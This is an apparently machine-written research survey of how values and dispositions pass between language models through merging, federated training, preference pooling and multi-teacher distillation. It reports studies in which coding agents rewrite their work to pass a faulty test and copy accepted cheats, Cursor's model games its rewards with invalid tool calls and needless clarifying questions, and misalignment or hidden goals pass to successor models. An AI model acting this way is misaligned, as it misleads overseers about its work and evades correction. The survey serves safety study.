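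Merging can dilute a trait that only one contributor has, whether good or bad, but traits that all contributors share are fairly secure. This helps reconcile the 2024 and 2026 findings. The specialists that Hammoud and colleagues used had been trained for expertise rather than harm, but they were weak at refusing. Only the assistant refused reliably, so merging could dilute that habit. In the later experiments with a benign partner, only one contributor was misaligned, and merging diluted the misalignment.

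The risk varies a lot. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) blended whole models with their own base versions, which had not yet learned to follow instructions or behave safely. A mix of 90 per cent tuned Gemma-3-12B and 10 per cent base scored 58 on a test of safety around toxic language. The tuned model scored 86 and the base 43, so a proportional blend would have scored 82. On following instructions, the same mix did better than proportional, scoring 76 against 77 for the tuned model and 19 for the base. Only the tuned model had both traits, and adding one-tenth of the base removed most of its advantage in safety but almost none of its advantage in following instructions.

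Some blends outperform both of the models they combine. On a difficult multiple-choice exam, the Gemma base scored 42.4 per cent and the tuned model 39.8, while a blend that gave the tuned model 40 per cent of the weight scored 44.3. A developer who chose a blend by its exam results would have picked one whose safety score was no better than the base's.

Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals by accident, and engineers can also use merging to restore them. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeMERGE*, for example, that training Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics raised its rate of harmful responses from 11.3 to 28.3 per cent. They trained a second adapter on examples of safe answers and merged it in, but only at layers where the mathematics training had drifted away from a direction associated with safety. They estimated that direction by subtracting an unaligned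 version of the model from an aligned one. Harmful responses fell to 8.8 per cent and mathematical accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent.

The choice of layers mattered. When Djuhera and colleagues picked layers by how far they had moved instead of by direction, harmful responses fell only to 17.4 per cent and mathematical accuracy dropped to 42.1. Simple averaging worked as well as any of the more elaborate methods. One of those, TIES, worked for one model on mathematics but failed in several other cases. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* reports similar success from adding the weight changes from specialist training to those from alignment training, using medical and financial versions of Llama 3.

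These repairs have side effects. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* examined sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights and found that merging to steer their alignment can degrade the text they write even when overall performance seems to improve. Repairs also need a source of the missing disposition. Hammoud and colleagues raised the score of their Llama and OpenBioLLM merge from 89.3 to 96.0 by choosing mixing coefficients with safety in mind, but their method assumes that at least one contributor is already well aligned. If every contributor has the same fault, every combination of them may have it too.

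## What happens when several parties train one shared set of network weights

Several parties can keep training one shared model instead of averaging their finished models once. Each party updates weights that the others are also changing, so whose values the model ends up with depends on the rule that combines the updates. Engineers mostly chose the existing rules to save bandwidth or protect privacy, and gave less thought to disagreements between the parties.

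### Influence by volume of data

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging so that phones could improve a shared model without uploading their owners' messages and photos. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of participants. Each participant trains its copy on its own data and sends back the updated weights. The server averages the returned copies, counting each in proportion to the number of examples it was trained on, and the next round starts from the average.

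Suppose one network weight is 1.0. Party 1 trains its copy on 600 examples and returns 1.5, while party 2 trains on 400 and returns 0.5. The new shared value is the average weighted by number of examples, 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1, and both parties start the next round from there. The common starting point matters, as it does in merging. When McMahan and colleagues averaged pairs of small networks trained on separate sets of handwritten digits, the average performed better than both networks only if the two had started from the same random weights.

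The method is meant to minimise the sum of the parties' errors, each weighted by that party's share of the data. This resembles Harsanyi's sum with priorities of 0.6 for party 1 and 0.4 for party 2, except that nobody negotiated the priorities, and they apply even if party 2 would never have agreed to them.

A party's data can also count twice, first in the number of training steps and again when the copies are averaged. In the original algorithm, each party adjusts its copy after every small batch of examples, so with batches of ten, party 1 takes 60 steps and party 2 takes 40. If every step moves the weight by 0.01, in opposite directions for the two parties, the copies come back at 1.6 and 0.6, and their average, weighted by amount of data, is 1.2. Party 1 has 1.5 times as much data as party 2 but 2.25 times as much influence on the average.

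*Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) cites a finding that corrupting as little as 0.5 per cent of the examples used to teach a model to follow instructions can significantly change its behaviour. AIs that can easily write training examples would therefore have reason to distrust a deal based on the volume of data each party contributes.

### When the parties want opposite things

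In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested federated averaging on users who give opposite answers to the same questions. They trained a small reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train a chatbot to produce high-scoring ones. Forty simulated users chose between the two responses in each pair. Half the pairs contrasted an elementary explanation with a PhD-level one, and the other half a humorous response with a serious one. The users formed four groups, one for each combination of tastes.

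With ten users in each group, the shared model predicted their choices correctly 50.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The effects of training on opposing preferences had largely cancelled out, but the model had still learned to recognise what the users disagreed about. After only ten more training steps on one user's data, a copy predicted that user's choices correctly 93.5 per cent of the time on average, slightly better than a model trained only on like-minded users. The shared model was therefore closer to an undecided model than to a compromise, and whoever trained it next could quickly push it either way.

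The researchers then made the groups unequal, so that 30 users preferred elementary explanations and 10 preferred PhD-level ones. The shared model matched the preferences of users who liked elementary, humorous responses about 98 per cent of the time, and of those who liked PhD-level, serious ones about 10 per cent of the time. The majority's preference prevailed almost always, rather than in proportion to its three-quarters share of users. The model also favoured one side on humour, although users were evenly split.

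Ten steps of personal training no longer helped the minority. Average accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent, but it reached 92 per cent when the server drew users evenly from the four groups, and 91 per cent when it ran the shared training for twice as long. The majority's dominance therefore depended partly on when training stopped. Real disagreements are also messier than these simulated ones. When Kim and colleagues used 34 people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, the shared model started at 61 per cent and personal training raised it only to 63.

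Another approach keeps the network weights on the server and asks each party only to score the model's answers. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) tried this with groups drawn from opinion surveys, such as the populations of different countries. Training on the average of the groups' scores did little for the worst-served group, while training only on the lowest score made the model worse overall. Their method records how well the model has served each group over time and gives higher priority to those it has served badly. For example, groups with records of 0.8 and 0.7 out of 1 would get priorities of about 27 and 73 per cent. This improved the worst-served group's result by up to 28 per cent compared with averaging.

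Critch and Russell's rule shifts priority towards whichever party predicts best, whereas here priority shifts towards whichever party is losing. Favouring the losing party might make it more willing to accept a shared model. But if the parties were AIs reporting their own scores, each could gain priority by pretending to be dissatisfied.

### Pooled comparisons follow a voting rule

Developers often collect comparisons from many people and train one reward model on all of them, without identifying who made each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that the standard method ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting score based on how often each option wins its comparisons, rather than by the average of everyone's utilities.

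Suppose party 1 supplies 60 per cent of the comparisons and party 2 supplies 40 per cent. They rate three possible responses as follows.

| Response | Party 1's utility | Party 2's utility | Weighted sum | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.4 |

A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent of those with C, so its Borda count is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, because both parties prefer it to C, so its Borda count is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. A therefore has the highest weighted sum, but B gets the highest score from the reward model.

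The reward model gives each response a single score and uses the gap between two scores to predict how often one response will beat the other. The best-fitting scores here are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. They imply that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 40 per cent. The error arises because B always beats C, which raises B's score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of Borda counts, which can fail to select an option that, like A, beats every other option head to head.

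The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score. The example also assumes that each party always chooses the response it rates higher. Some of these conditions are easy to break. A would win if C were not among the options, or if the developer asked about A and B more than twice as often as about each of the other pairs. Whoever writes the questions can therefore change the model's values without changing anyone's preferences or share of the data.

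Noise also affects the result. People choosing between nearly equal options often pick the one they like slightly less, and this reveals how small the difference is. In the example, if the parties get the large differences right, B wins only if they also choose it over C more than 80 per cent of the time, although they rate the two just 0.1 apart. Human raters may well choose B less often than that. AIs that can compare their own utilities precisely would choose it more often, so this method could serve them worse than it serves people.

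Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study how much average utility such methods can lose in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). They divide the best achievable average by the average the trained model delivers, which gives 0.60/0.46, or about 1.3, in the example. The worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to how sharply users' choices reflect their utilities. It can grow exponentially when training also keeps the model close to its starting point, as it usually does. Nash learning, an alternative that looks for responses that no other response beats on balance, has a much lower worst-case ratio and would choose A in the example.

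No method can always recover the weighted sum from comparisons alone. If party 1 rated B at 0.9 instead of 0.1, it would make the same choices, but the weighted sum for B would be 0.94 and B would be the right answer. Parties that want a sum of utilities have to report how strong their preferences are, which brings back the problem of a common scale.

Comparisons don't remove the incentive to lie either. Party 1 can get A chosen by claiming to prefer C to B, which cuts B's count to 0.8. If party 2 expects this, it can claim to prefer C to B as well. C then wins with a count of 1.4, although it has the lowest weighted sum of the three and is worth nothing to party 1.

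Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on real data from raters who had judged answers by two different standards, harmlessness and helpfulness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. The model trained on harmlessness judgments preferred the unsafe answer for 3.7 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 52.4 per cent for the model trained on helpfulness judgments and 25.1 per cent for the model trained on both. The researchers then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that disagreement between the standards produced a wide range. Choosing answers by the bottom of the range instead of the average reduced how often this model preferred the unsafe answer from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent.

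### Identical network weights, different conduct

Even if the parties settle on one set of network weights, copies running on those weights may behave differently, because a language model's output also depends on its context, the text it is given, which may include instructions, earlier messages and other agents' work. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares copies of the same model that have reasoned separately about the same case. One copy's apparent beliefs help predict another copy's behavior, but the second copy's own earlier reasoning is generally a better predictor, sometimes by a wide margin.

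Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how large the effect of context can be. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models, without changing any network weights. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that made the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

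In the main model, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, 94 per cent cheated if the record included a cheat marked as accepted, and 4 per cent if it contained only honest work. Rejecting cheats was only partly effective. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them also cheated.

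Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Each network included one planted agent that cheated persistently. On one problem, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating, but worked far better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

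Agents may have copied the cheat because the record seemed to permit it, or because it showed them a method that worked. Permission seems to be part of the reason, because changing only the label on the same cheat changed how many agents copied it. Either way, the tendency to cheat in such circumstances was already in the network weights, and testing an agent by itself would have missed most of it. Not every model showed this tendency. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the exact rates may not carry over to other work.

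*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found something similar in simulated stock trading. For 30 steps, several models kept to their assigned goal of maximising profit despite pressure to abandon it. But when two of them took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, they continued its drift.

### From context to network weights

The effect of a change in context can mostly disappear when the conversation is not carried over. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent.

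Stored memory can make unsafe behavior last longer. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents that gave no unsafe responses in a test began to give some once they could consult a memory of past successes and failures. A developer could reverse this by deleting the memory, provided that nothing had copied it elsewhere. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained cheating into one agent's network weights. The cheating spread through shared code and memory to some models that had not been trained to cheat, at rates that differed sharply between models.

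The change becomes part of the shared model when someone trains on what the agents did. One way to do this is context distillation, which trains a student model without the context to match a teacher model that has it. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses it to make the effect of a prompt permanent, and *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) uses a version of it to store what agents have learned from earlier attempts. The method copies whatever behaviour the context produces, good or bad. If a developer distilled Vaid's agents with the record of the accepted cheat in their context, a student that matched them perfectly would cheat 94 per cent of the time without that record.

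Ordinary reinforcement learning can have the same effect by accident. According to *RetroAgent* (2026), rewarding behaviour that occurs with a memory in the prompt also makes that behaviour more likely without the memory, if the two cases require similar changes to the network weights.

Cursor's shared coding model picked up two habits in this way. Jackson and colleagues describe how the company at first discarded training examples in which the model had made an invalid request to a software tool. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, which spared it the penalty for failing. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both habits, which could have reached every user of the shared model, and changed the rewards.

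Training a model on bad behaviour doesn't always make it behave badly in general, and the context given during training affects how far the behaviour spreads. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trains models under a special instruction, then divides the increase in a trait when the instruction is absent by the increase when it is present. If those increases are 2 and 10 points, the ratio is 0.2. A companion paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code while telling them that they were malicious and evil. The models showed no broad misalignment under ordinary prompts, but it appeared when a prompt called them evil, and to some extent when a prompt merely said that they wrote secure code.

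These results suggest that what a developer removes from the agents' transcripts before training could matter as much as which transcripts it keeps. A model trained on transcripts that include the record of accepted cheats may learn to cheat when its teammates do. If the developer cuts that record to save space, the model may instead learn from the same submissions to cheat whenever a test is faulty. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in a training set cause lasting misalignment. One test would be to train a separate copy of a model on each version of the transcripts and measure how much the share of agents that cheat alone changes from 7 per cent.

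## What a successor inherits from the models that teach it

Several companies now combine skills by training a group of specialist models and then having all of them teach a single student, which replaces them. The student may also take on its teachers' dispositions, and recent experiments suggest this can happen even when the training data has nothing to do with those dispositions.

### How several teachers train one student

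The usual method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates text and the teacher models score it. The student generates the text because, as Zhang (2026) explains in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, training only on a teacher's text would never expose it to the situations that its own mistakes lead to. For example, a student that tends to drop a minus sign halfway through a calculation needs to learn what to write after dropping it.

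The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a version with two teachers. Reflection, the company that makes Beam, trained an "agentic expert" on reasoning, coding and using tools, and an "alignment expert" on helpfulness, safety and conversation. At each training step, the student attempted 512 tasks eight times each. Software assigned each attempt to one expert by task type, then ran the attempt through that expert to get a probability for every possible next token at every position. It then adjusted the student's weights to bring the student's probabilities closer to the expert's, and the student received no other reward.

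The training reduces a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At a single position in the text it is

D = Σ p(v) · ln[p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous, and the reply can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The student gives "Sure" a probability of 80 per cent and "Sorry" 20 per cent, while the teacher gives them 10 and 90 per cent. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36. If training moves the student to 50–50, the divergence falls to 0.51, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

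"Reverse" means that the student's probabilities are the weights, so the words it is most likely to write count most. A variant that takes less compute looks only at the token the student actually wrote. "Sure" then scores ln 8, or 2.08, and "Sorry" scores −1.50. The student writes "Sure" four times out of five, so the average is again 1.36. But Zhang points out that with a real vocabulary, this variant can discourage a word without indicating what should replace it. Beam's version compares all of the roughly 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

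Other companies use more teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, which the Korean company Upstage trained separately in subjects including mathematics, web search, human preferences, safety and abstention. Each prompt goes to exactly one teacher, and the student learns only from the divergence between its predictions and that teacher's. Adding a reward for correct answers might have let the student surpass its teachers, but Upstage chose to aim for matching them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that supports an "effectively unbounded number of teachers" by keeping their network weights in shared storage and loading each one when needed. The number of teachers is therefore no longer much of a technical obstacle.

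Skills transfer well from teachers to student. In *Branch and Consolidate*, a student taught by six specialists recovered 97 per cent of their average improvement over their shared starting model, compared with 42 per cent for the best method that only averaged network weights. Beam's student scored 90.0 on a test of graduate-level science, against 90.2 for the agentic expert. On a test of reasoning over long documents, it scored 78.7, slightly above the alignment expert's 78.0 and well above the agentic expert's 66.3.

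The teachers may not have equal influence, even if each gets the same number of questions. The student in *Branch and Consolidate* wrote answers of about 5,500 tokens to general reasoning questions and 1,100 to perception questions. Averaging the divergence over all tokens would give the reasoning teacher five times the influence of the perception teacher. The paper therefore averages within each answer first, then gives every teacher an equal share. Beam's formula averages over all the tokens in a batch, so a long coding session counts for more than a short refusal. The imbalance matters only where the lessons would change the same network weights in different directions, which is hard to predict.

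### Patchwork or blend

When a different teacher supervises each type of task, training does not push the student towards a compromise between them. Suppose a safety teacher refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, and a coding teacher, which nobody trained to refuse, refuses only 25 per cent. If the safety teacher supervises conversations and the coding teacher supervises programming, a student that copies both perfectly will refuse 95 per cent of harmful requests in conversation and 25 per cent of those presented as programming tasks. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would refuse 60 per cent overall. A student that refused 60 per cent of each kind would get the same score, but the first student would be much easier to exploit, because a criminal could present harmful requests as programming tasks.

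When two teachers share a task, the student can learn a blend of them. Beam's experts split the instruction-following tasks equally, with one chosen at random for each attempt. The student's average divergence from its teachers is then lowest when its probabilities follow the rule that Lee, Kondor and Ngo used to combine agents, which multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them. If one teacher gives "Sure" a probability of 99 per cent and the other gives it 40 per cent, the student's best choice is 89 per cent, whereas a plain average would be about 70. The more certain teacher has more influence on the student, even though the engineers gave both teachers an equal share of the task.

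The alignment expert was the teacher for all of Beam's safety tasks, so a perfect student would have matched that expert on safety. Reflection measured how often each model refused or redirected harmful requests, and how often it answered harmless ones on sensitive subjects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the final scores and the percentage changes at each stage, and the other figures in the table are calculated from those.

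| Model | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment expert before reinforcement learning | about 86% | about 83% |
| Finished alignment expert | about 93% | about 74% |
| Student (Beam) | 88.9% | 81.5% |

The student was less strict than its only safety teacher. Distillation undid more than half of the increase in refusals that this expert had gained from reinforcement learning, and most of the overcaution that came with it. Reflection saw the same reversal in earlier versions of the model. Learning from the agentic expert may have made the student less strict, because all the tasks share the same network weights. Or the student may not have finished learning, since it started from ordinary fine-tuning on both experts' material. The agentic expert's own refusal rate would help to decide between these explanations, because an agentic expert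 as strict as the safety expert would be unlikely to be the cause.

Reflection also looked directly for a patchwork, which it called "split-braining". It placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts to see whether the student would reason worse when the prompt resembled the alignment expert's lessons. The student's reasoning did not get worse, but it showed the alignment expert's habits less reliably on these mixed tasks. Models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the alignment expert would. This looks more like a mild patchwork than a blend, and the habits affected were mostly matters of style.

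Beam's safety also varies with the setting. In conversation, it refused or redirected at least 83 per cent of harmful requests in every category of harm, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never exceeded about 65 per cent. In another test, a simulated user gradually led a tool-using model towards a harmful goal. Beam went along in 14.5 per cent of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 13.7 per cent, and five of the twelve other models did better than Beam. A patchwork would produce this unevenness, as would many other things. Beam's safety training did include tasks with tools, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is uneven in the opposite direction.

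A patchwork poses a problem for the fixed view. Because different contributors shaped how the successor converses and how it programs, priorities estimated from its conversations would not predict what it does when programming.

### Correct answers that carry an attitude

Routing matters less if a teacher passes on its attitudes whatever subject it teaches. Tang and Yen (2026) tested this in *Imprinting* with two teachers, both trained from Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios. One learned to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and the other learned to avoid it. Both remained about equally good at science questions and at refusing plainly harmful requests.

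The teachers then answered thousands of ordinary questions, mostly in science and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and used only the correct answers. They trained separate students on each teacher's answers. No student shared a base model with its teacher, because the students came from other model families.

The researchers tested each student by having it act as a manager who could either advance an objective at a stated risk to people or accept a loss to avoid that risk. Harm avoidance is the percentage of cases in which a model avoided the risk. The teachers scored 25 and 56 per cent.

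| Student and training | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full answers | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, telltale tokens left out | 31.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher only scores | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, full answers | 28.1% | 51.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, telltale tokens left out | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, teacher only scores | 33.4% | 42.5% |

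The "telltale" tokens are places where the two teachers, given the same text so far, would have written different next words. They made up about 2 per cent of the answers and included unremarkable words such as "how", "rather" and "hold", which were telltale only in some places. A person reading the answers would be unlikely to spot them. When training skipped those positions, the gap between the two students shrank by 29 per cent for Qwen and 59 per cent for Granite. Skipping the same number of random positions made no such difference.

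Rewriting the answers didn't remove the effect either. Tang and Yen had other models paraphrase all of them, and students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often in every pairing tested.

In the rows where the teacher only scored, the student wrote all the text itself, as in Beam's method. The transfer was weaker, and for Qwen it came almost entirely from the harm-accepting teacher. A student scored by the unmodified teacher avoided harm 35.5 per cent of the time. The harm-avoiding teacher barely raised that rate, while the harm-accepting teacher lowered it by seven percentage points. These students also worked on a different set of questions, so the comparison with the other rows is rough.

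The students seem to have inherited a particular way of weighing objectives against harm, rather than a general tendency to be safe or dangerous. Their willingness to comply with plainly harmful requests was not consistently related to the teacher, and the students that avoided harm more often were also more reluctant to act when only property was at risk.

The inherited attitude also persisted after later training. Tang and Yen gave some students a round of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This raised harm avoidance in all of them, but the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher reached only 39 per cent, against 52 per cent for a student of the unmodified teacher. The corresponding Granite students reached 66 and 73 per cent. Safety training on examples of safe answers alone instead lowered harm avoidance to below 8 per cent in every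 student.

These effects may be smaller in other settings. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers built from a Mistral model, the transfer was weaker, and one student showed hardly any. They had also made the teachers differ as much as possible on one disposition, whereas a company's maths and coding specialists may differ less. In the main experiments, each student had only one teacher. In a supplementary test, replacing responses from the harm-accepting teacher with responses from the unmodified one raised harm avoidance without a significant loss of accuracy, so a second teacher can at least weaken the first one's influence.

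### Where the inherited misalignment appears

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the student of a teacher that misbehaves on only one kind of task will misbehave on that task or on whatever task its training examples covered. This question is closer to the one that routing raises.

The researchers divided requests by subject (medicine, finance and sport) and by task (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising), giving twelve combinations. They trained each teacher to give harmful responses in one combination. The student started as a copy of the teacher from before that training, then learned from the teacher on harmless prompts.

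In distillation, one model can write the text and another can score it, whereas ordinary training on a teacher's answers combines these roles. In one experiment, one misaligned model wrote the responses and another supplied the probabilities for the student to match. The table shows the percentage of the student's responses that were coherent but misaligned.

| Teacher misaligned on | Text from a model misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Finance tutoring | Sports summaries |
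|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 74.8% | 45.2% | 25.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% | 26.5% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 20.8% | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% | 24.5% |

A student's pattern of faults depends heavily on which model teaches it and hardly at all on which model wrote the text it studies. A student of the medical tutor became dangerous as a tutor and adviser, even when all the text it studied came from a model whose faults were in summarising sport.

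The choice of training prompts affected how much misalignment the student acquired. With Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave misaligned responses 83 per cent of the time, and the student did so 7 per cent of the time before distillation. The student's rate rose to 67 per cent when it was trained on its own responses to 1,200 varied everyday prompts, but only to 25 per cent with 7,500 mathematics problems. Mathematics problems reveal less about how a teacher would treat a person, but apparently they still reveal something.

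Askin and colleagues removed every student response that a separate AI judged misaligned, about 15 to 20 per cent of them, before the student could learn from them. After the same number of passes through the prompts, the student was still about as misaligned as when trained without the filter.

Misalignment also spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. This matters for Beam's design, because companies route lessons by type of task. If a teacher's faults also spread by type of task, engineers may be able to guess where they will appear in the student. But misalignment did spread easily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling somebody what to do.

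Misalignment was easier to repair than to cause. When Askin and colleagues gave already misaligned students an aligned teacher, misalignment fell almost to its original level with every method, regardless of the task on which it began, but misaligned teachers never made their students quite as misaligned as themselves. This is probably because the models had been through extensive safety training before anyone tampered with them, so an aligned teacher was pushing them back towards something they had already learned. The results therefore do not show that an aligned teacher could correct a successor that had never learned good behaviour. The experiments also did not have an aligned and a misaligned teacher train the same student at once, which is the case that matters most for a joint successor.

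### The dispute over subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues use the term subliminal learning for cases where a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from training data with no apparent meaning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard everything except the numbers and train a student model on those. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then sometimes says cats.

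Cloud and colleagues tied this to shared initialisation, meaning that teacher and student start from the same network weights. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its preference for cats is a, and its output on number lists is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises its a to 1, so its number output also becomes 1. Training the student to match that output raises its a and b equally, to 0.5 each. The student now has half the teacher's preference for cats, although it was trained only on numbers. If the student's preference for cats were instead held in a third weight, the student could match the numbers without gaining that preference. Cloud and colleagues also tested teachers and students from separately initialised models and found no transfer.

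If this account were complete, it would limit what rival AIs could pass to a common successor. At most one of them could share its starting weights with the successor, unless they all came from the same base.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of adapters. An adapter's rank is the width of its two thin tables, and the 65,000-number adapter described at the start of this report has rank 8. A student of a Qwen model that preferred cats picked up the preference most strongly at rank 8, while a preference for eagles needed rank 64. The effect faded at much higher or lower ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the network's weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student originally mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's standard opening instruction, it mentioned them in 50 per cent of answers when that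 instruction was present, but in only 13 per cent when it was absent. An auditor who tested this student without the instruction would have missed most of the change.

Angela Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree with both accounts in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. (Yu-Chien Tang co-wrote *Imprinting*.) They used families of small models whose histories differ in controlled ways, which let them change the starting weights, the order of the training data, or both. They ran thousands of trials with number lists and counted a transfer when a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. The table shows the results for Pythia, their main family of models.

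| What teacher and student share | Runs with transfer | Median effect in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Chance would rarely push the last figure above about 2 per cent, so shared starting weights are not necessary. They still make a large difference in Pythia. A typical successful transfer between unrelated models moved the preference by less than one percentage point, although a few moved it by far more. Transfer also occurred in 14 per cent of runs between Pythia and OLMo, a second family with a different architecture. It occurred in Pythia even when Tang and colleagues trained all the network weights with a simple optimiser, so it cannot be only a by-product of adapters.

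The three sets of results conflict less than the papers' claims do. Cloud and colleagues showed that transfer happens between models with the same start. Their failures with other pairs show that transfer is harder there, but are too few to establish that it is impossible. Nief and colleagues' failure to find transfer under full training can't establish that either, because they used two chat models and particular settings. Tang and colleagues searched a very wide range of settings for any transfer at all. Such a search can prove that transfer is possible, but it is a poor way to learn how often it would happen in an ordinary training run, particularly as some of their strongest cross-model results came after training so long that it damaged the student's language. Most of their detailed work used a model with 160 million weights, far fewer than Beam's 501 billion.

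The part of Tang and colleagues' study more relevant to successors is probably its test of on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote ordinary text instead of number lists and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. Sharing a base model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the pairs, the student learned more from the teacher built on a different model than from one built on its own.

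This happens because a teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" slightly too much probability in many contexts, and a student that matches all the teacher's probabilities learns this directly, even if the word never appears in the training text. When Tang and colleagues limited the comparison to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, transfer dropped sharply. The result therefore points to a second, much wider channel and doesn't refute Cloud and colleagues' explanation of what happens with number lists. Beam and Solar Open 2 also use this wider channel to teach their students.

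Models also differ in how well they transmit a preference and how readily they acquire one. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. AIs that agreed to provide equal shares of a successor's training examples might therefore have very unequal influence over it, and testing the teachers' preferences beforehand would not fully reveal the imbalance. In one comparison, a teacher trained on first-person documents expressing love of bears developed a stronger preference than one trained on third-person documents, but the first teacher's students acquired less of it.

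None of these experiments settles how closely a large successor would resemble its teachers. Animal preferences are easy to measure but unimportant, and the studies of harm and misalignment used students with only 7 to 14 billion weights. A company that trains several specialists and a student from one base model could run a more direct test. It could give one specialist an unusual but harmless attitude, keep the routing unchanged, and check whether the student shows that attitude only in the tasks that specialist taught.

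## Whether AIs can pass agreed values to a successor they design

AIs that agreed to merge their values would have to do the work that human engineers did in the distillation experiments, to a standard each AI accepted. They might fail to give the successor the agreed goal, or one of them might secretly give it a different goal.

### Trusting a mind one cannot predict

An AI usually builds a successor because the successor will be better at something, so the designer can't predict in detail what the successor will do. A chess player can't predict every move of a stronger program, or they would already play as well as it does, but they can still be confident that it will win. The designer needs the same kind of confidence that whatever the successor does will serve the agreed goal.

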